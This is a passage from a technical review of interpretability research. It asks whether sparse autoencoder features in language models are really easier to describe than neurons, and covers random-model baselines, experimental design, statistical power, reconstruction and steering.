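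A test without written descriptions can rank SAE features and raw coordinates in the opposite order from a test that uses them. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) compares the two in DINO, an image model, on photographs of birds. At every layer tested, the raw coordinates had higher monosemanticity scores than the SAE features, but lower scores when a language model wrote descriptions and simulated activations from them. Monosemanticity scores don't depend on a written description, but the two scores also differ in other ways, and DINO's raw coordinates aren't MLP neurons.

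### Features from a model that has learned nothing

Removing the explainer doesn't show whether a recognisable pattern comes from the model's training. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. One version used the weights from before training. In two others, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, either throughout the model or everywhere except the token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input.

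The control kept the trained weights but gave every token a new random vector each time it occurred, so features had no consistent representation of a word to respond to.

Llama 3.1 70B described and scored 100 features from each SAE. In the largest model, the fuzzing scores for the random versions overlapped with the trained version's, while the control stayed near chance. In the smallest model, the random versions scored relatively low. Heap and colleagues note that Bricken and colleagues also found a clear difference between trained and random versions of a one-layer model, so the overlap seems to grow with model size.

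The features of the random models are mostly very simple. One fires on the word "papers" and another on "small". A random layer scrambles a token's vector, but the same token still produces a similar result each time, and an SAE can find it. Heap and colleagues make the idea more general. Suppose the input is a sparse combination of properties, x = Dz + ε, where z holds the few active properties, D their directions and ε some noise. After multiplication by any matrix W,

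Wx = (WD)z + Wε

The same properties remain, but with new directions. In small experiments, random MLPs seemed to make their inputs easier to rebuild from a few active features. Heap and colleagues leave open whether random networks mainly preserve the sparse structure of their input or add to it.

To tell simple features from complex ones, they measured how widely a feature's activation is spread over different tokens. If pᵥ is the share of its activation that falls on token v in its top exemplars, the entropy is

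H = −Σᵥ pᵥ log₂ pᵥ

The entropy is 0 bits for a feature that fires on only one token and 3 bits for one that fires equally often on eight. It rose in later layers of trained models but tended to stay low in random models. Features with higher entropy generally had worse descriptions. Only the trained models had features that fired on many different tokens and still had good descriptions, a difference that can't be seen in an average score.

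### Dictionaries with frozen parts

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used a trained language model but made part of the SAE random. An SAE has an encoder, which decides how strongly each feature is active, and a decoder, which holds the features' directions. The first baseline has a random decoder that never changes. The second has a "soft-frozen" decoder, whose directions can move during training but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. The third has a frozen random encoder and learns only the decoder and the activation thresholds.

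GPT-4o-mini wrote explanations for 200 features per SAE from the middle of Gemma 2 2B, then scored them with a test much like detection. Features from the ordinary SAE averaged 0.90 and those from the soft-frozen one 0.88. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7.

They also used tests that need no descriptions. Sparse probing finds the feature that best separates texts with a known property, such as positive sentiment, and measures how well it classifies new texts. Causal editing swaps feature values between two cities, such as Paris and Tokyo, and checks whether this changes the model's answer about the country but not its answers about other facts. Explained variance is the share of the activations' variation that the SAE reproduces.

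| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues overstate their result when they say their baselines match fully trained SAEs. No single baseline matches them on every measure. Across three layers in two models, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing.

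The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point r can be written as

d = 0.8 r + 0.6 u

where u is any direction perpendicular to r. Training can choose u, so d can reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with almost any direction the SAE needs. Two random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304-dimensional residual stream typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen direction has practically no chance of coming within 0.8 of an arbitrary true one, but a similarity of 0.6 may be enough to be useful.

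More importantly for description scores, the encoder is trained in both the frozen-decoder and soft-frozen versions. The encoder determines which texts activate a feature, and the description score depends on those texts. The 0.88 therefore shows that a feature can be easy to describe when its decoder direction is partly random, but it doesn't show that random activation patterns are easy to describe. The frozen-encoder version tests that directly, and it does much worse. The low scores of Paulo and colleagues' untrained SAE also suggest that random activation patterns are hard to describe.

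Korznikov and colleagues' experiment with artificial data supports their broader point better. They generated activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. About 20 directions were active at a time, and some were active much more often than others. Four types of SAE each explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, nearly all among the most frequently active, and the fourth recovered 43%. An SAE can therefore reproduce activations fairly well and still miss most of the directions that produced them.

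### How much of the lead over neurons is at stake

Let N be the average score of a trained model's neurons, F that of its SAE features, and F₀ that of SAE features from a random copy of the model. The features' lead is

F − N = (F − F₀) + (F₀ − N)

In an invented example with N = 0.60, F = 0.76 and F₀ = 0.74, features lead neurons by 0.16, but features from a model that has learned nothing already lead by 0.14. A high F₀ means an SAE can beat neurons just by assigning features to common words in the input. Sparsity helps because a feature that fires on one word is easy to describe, but sparsity alone isn't enough. The control's SAEs also allowed only 32 active features per token, yet their descriptions scored near chance.

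The trained model's features may reach similar scores by responding to more complex patterns, so we can't conclude that 0.14 of the lead is spurious. Heap and colleagues also didn't score neurons, so their experiment doesn't show whether the lead over neurons is larger in trained models than in random ones.

Both teams blame the metric. Heap and colleagues say their result doesn't imply that SAEs fail to find meaningful features in trained models, and Korznikov and colleagues say they are critiquing evaluation methods rather than judging SAEs. This reply is convincing up to a point, since "papers" is a correct description of a feature that fires on "papers", and a scorer should reward it. Random baselines therefore don't undermine the claim that features are easier to describe than neurons, only the further claim that features score higher because they reveal more of what the model has learned.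 Bricken and colleagues' test of promoted tokens is better evidence for that further claim.

### Many features with the same label

*Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) sorts critiques of automatic descriptions into three groups. Baseline critiques, such as those of Heap and colleagues and Korznikov and colleagues, show that random or degenerate units also score well. Precision critiques, such as that of Ma and colleagues, concern scoring that is too lenient on broad descriptions. Causal critiques, such as that of Huang and colleagues, concern descriptions that predict a unit's activation but not its effect.

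Dropping the written description leaves three problems unsolved. A feature that fires only on "papers" would probably make the intruder easy to find, even in a random model. If the intruder is unrelated to the other examples, the test doesn't cover near misses. The judge also never sees how the unit affects the model's output.

McCann adds a fourth problem, that many features can share one description. McCann reanalysed 722 features that people had labelled in Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M, without training an SAE or using a language model to write or score anything. The features have only 235 different labels, 82% share a label with at least one other feature, and 101 are labelled "plural nouns".

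These figures probably overstate the problem for a typical dictionary, because nearly all the most common labels concern grammatical number or gender, and McCann acknowledges that many of the Gemma features come from the same conceptual region. The count is also unclear, since the paper lists 470 and 277 labelled features and mentions one duplicate, which would leave 746. McCann argues that machine-written labels must collide at least as often, but these labels average only three words, and longer descriptions could separate features that share a short one.

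One of McCann's proposed remedies divides a description's detection score by the number of features that share it, so a score of 0.95 for "plural nouns" would fall to 0.009. This would be a poor way to compare neurons with features, because the more units a researcher labels, the more of them will share a label. Scores for a dictionary of 131,000 features would fall further than scores for a layer of 14,336 neurons, even if each description were equally accurate. McCann's other proposal tests whether a description can distinguish a feature's texts from those of the most similar features. Like EleutherAI's counterexamples, this test would be hard to apply equally to neurons, although it is fair to expect a description meant to identify one feature to distinguish it from similar ones.

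## What a fair comparison requires

Researchers have to decide which difference they want to measure before comparing neurons with sparse features. "Features are easier to describe" may mean that features score higher in one pipeline, or that they would still score higher if each kind of unit had the best pipeline anyone could find. Data that support the first claim usually can't settle the second.

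### The gap, the interaction and the best-for-each gap

Let F(e, s) and N(e, s) be the average scores of features and neurons when explainer e writes the descriptions and scorer s grades them. Here, e also covers the exemplars, the prompt and the number of attempts. The gap in one pipeline is

G(e, s) = F(e, s) − N(e, s)

This is useful to someone who has already chosen a pipeline and wants to know which units it describes better. The six matched comparisons all estimated this kind of gap.

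The interaction is the change in the gap when a new explainer e′ replaces e:

I = G(e′, s) − G(e, s)

The interaction between unit type and explainer shows whether the new explainer helps one kind of unit more than the other. If it is zero, neurons and features gain equally.

The best-for-each gap lets every explainer spend the same amount on each unit, then takes the highest average found for each kind:

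B(s) = maxₑ F(e, s) − maxₑ N(e, s)

Comparing the highest score any explainer has reached for neurons with the highest for features comes closest to testing whether features are inherently easier to describe. The result is provisional, because a future explainer could raise either score.

The three quantities can differ a lot. The first two rows of this table repeat the earlier invented example of an explainer before and after training on neurons, and the third row adds an explainer trained on features.

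| Explainer | Neurons | Features | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Trained on neurons | 0.60 | 0.58 | −0.02 |
| Trained on features | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.18 |

Replacing the neuron-trained explainer with the feature-trained one gives an interaction of 0.20. The best-for-each gap is 0.66 − 0.60 = 0.06.

All three definitions use the same scorer throughout, because subtracting gaps measured in different kinds of score gives a meaningless number. Researchers can still check whether features score higher than neurons under every scorer. Using the most favourable scorer for each kind of unit would only give an advantage to the kind with the more lenient scorer.

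### A crossed design

In a crossed design, every explainer describes every unit and every scorer grades every description. The procedure could run as follows.

1. Choose one model, several of its layers and one text corpus. Read neurons and features at the same site, which for MLP neurons means training the SAE on the hidden layer.
2. Fix the dictionary and the sampling rule before scoring anything. Count each polarity of a gated neuron as a unit, and report how many units drop out because they have too few activating texts.
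3. Split the corpus into three parts: one for exemplars, one for choosing among descriptions and one for final scores. Take exemplars from the same activation quantiles for neurons and features. If top exemplars are also of interest, run them as a separate condition.
4. Use at least one general-purpose explainer, one trained on neurons and one trained on features. Give each the same number of attempts, k, and the same number of tokens per unit.
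5. Use several scorers, including one that penalises descriptions for being too broad as well as too narrow, such as correlation on a uniform sample of text.
6. Train the simulator on equal numbers of neurons and features, or don't train it at all.
7. Choose the best of the k descriptions on the second part of the corpus and report its score on the third. Choose the best explainer for each kind of unit on a separate set of units.
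8. Score random controls for both kinds: descriptions swapped between units, and units from a copy of the model with random weights.
9. Report the gap at each level of activation density as well as overall.

Step 4 limits both attempts and tokens because matching only one can hide a difference in effort. According to usage figures published by Choi and colleagues, their explainer processed 50.8 billion input tokens and generated 595 million output tokens for about 22.9 million descriptions. That is roughly 2,200 input tokens and 26 output tokens per description, or 55,000 input tokens for the 25 attempts at each polarity. An agent that tests its own hypotheses could use that many tokens in a single attempt.

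Training a simulator on both kinds of unit doesn't guarantee that it handles them equally well. Researchers could check this with artificial units whose correct description they know. One unit might fire only on days of the week, and another might do the same but also have small random activations on all other tokens, as a gated neuron does. If the simulator scores lower on the second unit even with the correct description, the difference comes from the scoring.

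The density breakdown matters because no single threshold is fair in every respect. Shabalin and Piotrowski recommend keeping about 64 neurons per token. At that threshold, each polarity of a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B would still fire, on average, nearly six times as often as a feature in the earlier example of a 131,072-entry dictionary. Keeping only 11 neurons would make the averages equal but discard much more of what the layer does. Comparing neurons and features that fire about equally often avoids that loss, if enough of both exist at the same density.

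### Which features to sample

A uniform random sample of a dictionary can look very different from the features that are active on an ordinary token. Shabalin and Piotrowski use "neuron features" for transcoder features that nearly copy a single neuron. In a Gemma 3 4B transcoder about two-thirds of the way through the model, they make up 8.9% of the dictionary but 63.8% of all feature activations.

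If a researcher samples 100 features uniformly from that dictionary, about nine will be near copies of neurons. If the researcher samples features in proportion to how often they fire, about 64 will be. Uniform sampling estimates how describable the dictionary's features are on average, while weighting by firing frequency estimates this for the features someone would encounter while reading a text. Both are reasonable, but the neurons need the same sampling rule.

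For a narrower comparison, each neuron feature can also be paired with its matching neuron. The two point in nearly the same direction and differ mainly in when they fire, so comparing how well they can be described would show how much a stricter firing threshold improves a description. The comparison would leave out features that combine several neurons.

A dictionary also depends on the random seed used to train it. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their seed, and counted a feature as shared if the other transcoder had one with closely matching directions. Transcoders with about 256,000 features shared 20,400 of them, while those with a million shared only 22,000, close to the 20,480 neuron polarities in the layer. They cite earlier work that found similar disagreement between SAEs. A study that scores one dictionary therefore measures the results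 of one training run, and training several would show how much the average score varies.

### How many units to score

A study also needs enough units to tell a real gap from chance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of questions needed to compare two language models on the same test. Each question gives a pair of scores, and the formula uses the variance of the difference between them. Neurons and features are different units, so there are no pairs and the two variances add up:

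n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² (σ_N² + σ_F²) / δ²

Here n is the number of units of each kind, δ is the gap to be detected, and σ_N and σ_F are the standard deviations of the scores of individual neurons and features. For a 5% false-positive rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real gap (80% power), the z values are 1.96 and 0.84. If both standard deviations are 0.25 and δ is 0.05, then

n = 2.8² × (0.0625 + 0.0625) / 0.0025 = 392

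| Gap to detect | Units of each kind if σ = 0.25 | If σ = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 98 | 36 |
| 0.05 | 392 | 142 |
| 0.02 | 2,450 | 882 |

The standard deviation of 0.25 is an assumption, which a small pilot study could replace with an estimate. The interquartile ranges in Paulo and colleagues' fuzzing results suggest standard deviations of about 0.12 to 0.14, so studies that use fuzzing may need far fewer units. Templeton and colleagues used 100 features and 100 neurons. With a standard deviation of 0.25, samples of that size would reliably detect only gaps of about 0.10 or more.

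Showing that neurons match features is harder than failing to find a difference. With 100 of each, a measured gap of zero would have a 95% confidence interval of about −0.07 to 0.07, so either kind could still be ahead. Researchers could decide in advance that any gap under 0.05 is too small to matter, and claim a match only if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −0.05 and 0.05. To have an 80% chance of showing a match when the true gap is zero, they would need about 430 of each.

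These calculations treat every unit as independent, but units in the same layer may have similar scores. Miller recommends clustered standard errors for related test questions, and finds that they can be more than three times as large as the ordinary ones. Suppose that 392 neurons and 392 features come from four layers, and that the true gap varies between layers with a standard deviation of 0.05. Sampling units contributes a standard error of 0.018 and sampling layers contributes 0.025, which combine to 0.031. A measured gap of 0.05 is then not significant for the whole model, although it could be significant for those four layers. Scoring more units in the same layers would help only slightly, because the 0.025 from sampling layers would remain.

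A crossed design with three explainers and three scorers produces nine gaps, some of which may look significant by chance. If all nine true gaps were zero and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 37%. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing model evaluations, reanalysed a public comparison of language models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not significant after correction for the number of comparisons. In the crossed design, dividing the 5% error rate by nine would raise the required sample from 392 units of each kind to about 650. Naming one main comparison in advance avoids this increase, as long as the others are treated as exploratory.

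### What the interaction costs

The interaction is harder to measure because it combines four averages, each with its own sampling error. If all four cells contain different units, its variance is 4σ²/n. A change of 0.05 in the gap then requires

n = 2.8² × 4 × 0.0625 / 0.0025 = 784

units per cell, or 3,136 in total.

The comparison needs fewer units if the same ones pass through both pipelines, because a unit that is hard to describe tends to score low in both. If a unit's two scores have correlation ρ, the comparison needs 784(1 − ρ) neurons and the same number of features, each scored twice. With ρ = 0.5, that is 392 of each. Parkhamchuk and Payne found a correlation of 0.81 between the scores of two explainers, which would reduce the number to about 149 of each.

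Pairing can make small differences much easier to detect. Choi and colleagues compared human and machine descriptions of the same 100 neurons and found an average score difference of only 0.06, with a p-value of 4 × 10⁻⁹. This implies that the differences for individual neurons had a standard deviation of about 0.09. If the human had described 100 other neurons, and scores had a standard deviation of 0.25, the same average difference would not have been significant.

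At Choi and colleagues' price of $0.046 per neuron, describing 3,136 units would cost about $144. That price covers both polarities, so the total would be about half that if each polarity counts as a unit. It includes 25 descriptions per polarity and their simulation, but not collecting activations, training an SAE or training the simulator.

Stricter scoring would cost far more. Testing one description of each unit on 10,000 ordinary texts would cost about $3.60 per unit, or $11,000 for all 3,136, at the rate implied by Paulo and colleagues' estimate for simulation with Llama 70B. That is still about half the $21,000 that Choi and colleagues spent on their full database, so money is not the main obstacle to measuring the interaction for a model with public SAEs.

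### How much of the layer the descriptions recover

An average score gives every unit equal weight, even though some contribute far more to a layer's activity than others. Let vᵢ be the variance of neuron i's activation on ordinary text, and rᵢ the correlation between its activation and the predictions made from its description. Even after the best possible rescaling, those predictions leave a share 1 − rᵢ² of the variance unexplained. Because neurons are separate coordinates, their squared errors add up, and the share of the layer's variance that the descriptions recover is

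R = Σᵢ vᵢ rᵢ² / Σᵢ vᵢ

Suppose a layer has two neurons, one with 90% of the variance and one with 10%. If the first scores 0.3 and the second 0.9, the average score is 0.6 but R is only 16%. Swapping the scores leaves the average at 0.6 and raises R to 74%. The formula requires correlations from ordinary text, so it can't use scores that come mostly from top-activating excerpts.

For features, researchers have to rebuild the layer from the predicted strengths, because feature directions overlap and their errors can cancel or reinforce one another. If f̂ᵢ is the strength predicted from feature i's description, then

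R = 1 − E‖x − b − Σᵢ f̂ᵢ dᵢ‖² / E‖x − x̄‖²

where x̄ is the average activation vector and E is the average over tokens. Even perfect descriptions would miss whatever the dictionary misses. If a dictionary explains 85% of the variance and imperfect descriptions recover 40% of that, R is 34%. Arora and colleagues count this unexplained remainder among their reasons for preferring neurons, which leave none when all of them are included.

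However, neurons leave a reconstruction error when researchers keep only the most active ones. In Shabalin and Piotrowski's test on Gemma 3 4B, this error was larger than the total variance of the MLP's output, probably because the model rescales that output afterwards. They trained a linear map to correct the neurons' output but don't report training one for the transcoders, so a fair comparison would correct both in the same way. It would also separately measure how much the error affects the model's predictions, since a large reconstruction error can have little effect on them.

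### Running a model on descriptions

EleutherAI tried to measure recovery directly by replacing an SAE's encoder with a language model that uses the descriptions to predict feature strengths. If the predictions were perfect, the original model would behave just as it does with the SAE in place. In preliminary experiments, replacing the whole encoder almost completely destroyed the performance of Gemma 2 9B.

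To find out why, the researchers tested the parts of the task separately on an SAE with 131,000 features, about 50 of them active on a token. They gave Llama 3.1 8B a feature's description and a 32-token text, and had it predict whether the feature was active on the last token. It identified 34% of the active features from descriptions based on top exemplars and 42% from descriptions based on the whole activation range. Llama 3.1 70B did little better, at 44%. Giving the smaller model each description's fuzzing score helped more, raising the figure to 58%, so the scores carry information about which descriptions to trust.

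Missing half of the active features would not prevent a usable reconstruction if the strongest ones were among those found. When EleutherAI kept only the 20% of active features with the highest activations, the model's predictions diverged from the original by the same order of magnitude as with the full SAE. False positives were a bigger problem. Llama correctly rejected about 90% of inactive features, but the remaining 10% of 131,000 is about 13,000 features wrongly marked as active. Since it correctly identified only about 21 active features, its precision was about 0.16%. EleutherAI estimates that a usable reconstruction would require correctly rejecting 99.9% to 99.99% of inactive features.

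The descriptions also revealed little about how strongly a feature was active. When the researchers gave Llama only active features and asked it to rate their strength from 0 to 9, its answers correlated with the true activations at 0.16 to 0.21. Simulation scores are usually higher, partly because they also reward a simulator for recognising tokens on which the unit is inactive.

Paulo and Belrose, who ran this experiment, later described its results as mostly negative. The experiment used models from 2024, and a stronger simulator would probably make fewer mistakes. It also did not include neurons. The same 90% accuracy on a layer of 14,336 neurons with 32 active would produce about 1,400 false alarms, or 45 per active neuron, compared with about 260 per active feature in the SAE. A larger dictionary may therefore have better individual descriptions but still be harder to simulate from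 them.

Recovery shouldn't become the only target either. Natural-language autoencoders train one model to describe a whole activation vector in text and another to reconstruct the vector from that text. Their developers expected this training to reduce confabulation (false claims in the text), because removing true claims harmed reconstruction more than removing false ones. But when *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) repeated the procedure on three open models, confabulation rose as reconstruction improved. An explainer trained to maximise R could also confabulate more as R rises. The paper's test gives explanations to an independent model and checks whether that model predicts better from the right explanation than from a mismatched one. The swapped descriptions in step 8 apply the same idea to single units.

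### Whether a well-described unit is more useful

Researchers often want interpretable units so that they can change a model's behaviour, but success at this has to be measured separately from interpretability. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether description scores predict success at steering, which means amplifying a feature to push the model's output towards a concept. They trained 90 SAEs across three models (Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 3B), five designs and six levels of sparsity.

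The description score was a language model's accuracy on a form of detection. For steering, Wang and colleagues added the feature's direction v to the residual stream,

x′ = x + α m v

where m is a scale such as the feature's maximum activation and α sets the strength. A judge rated each reply from 0 to 2 on three qualities: whether it expressed the concept (C), followed the instruction (I) and read fluently (L). The steering score is their harmonic mean, 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/L), so a reply that fails completely on any one of them scores zero.

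Kendall's rank correlation between the average description scores and steering scores of the 90 SAEs was 0.30, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.16 to 0.42. Ignoring ties, the SAE with the higher description score in a pair also steered better about 65% of the time. The correlation was strongest, at 0.54, among SAEs with about 50 features active per token. Among the least sparse SAEs, with 520 or 820 active, the correlations were slightly negative but not significant.

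Wang and colleagues then selected features that had a large effect on the model's next-token probabilities when amplified. This more than doubled the average steering score in all three models, for example from 0.133 to 0.328 in Gemma 2 2B. The percentage improvement in steering had almost no correlation with interpretability (−0.07). They report this as the link between interpretability and steering vanishing, but a more interpretable SAE can improve by a smaller percentage and still steer better both before and after selection. For example, selection could raise a less interpretable SAE from 0.10 to 0.20 (a 100% improvement) and a more interpretable one from 0.20 to 0.36 (80%). The result therefore shows that description scores don't predict how much an SAE gains from selection, but it doesn't show whether they still predict how well the selected features steer.

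The study compared whole SAEs and included no neurons. To compare the usefulness of neurons and features, researchers would have to steer with both and tune the strength separately for each unit, because the same amplification can affect different units very differently. Wang and colleagues' procedure would suit this. They tried six strengths on five prompts, kept the best strength and scored it on five other prompts. Without such a test, a lead of 0.05 in description scores gives little reason to expect that features will steer a model better than neurons.
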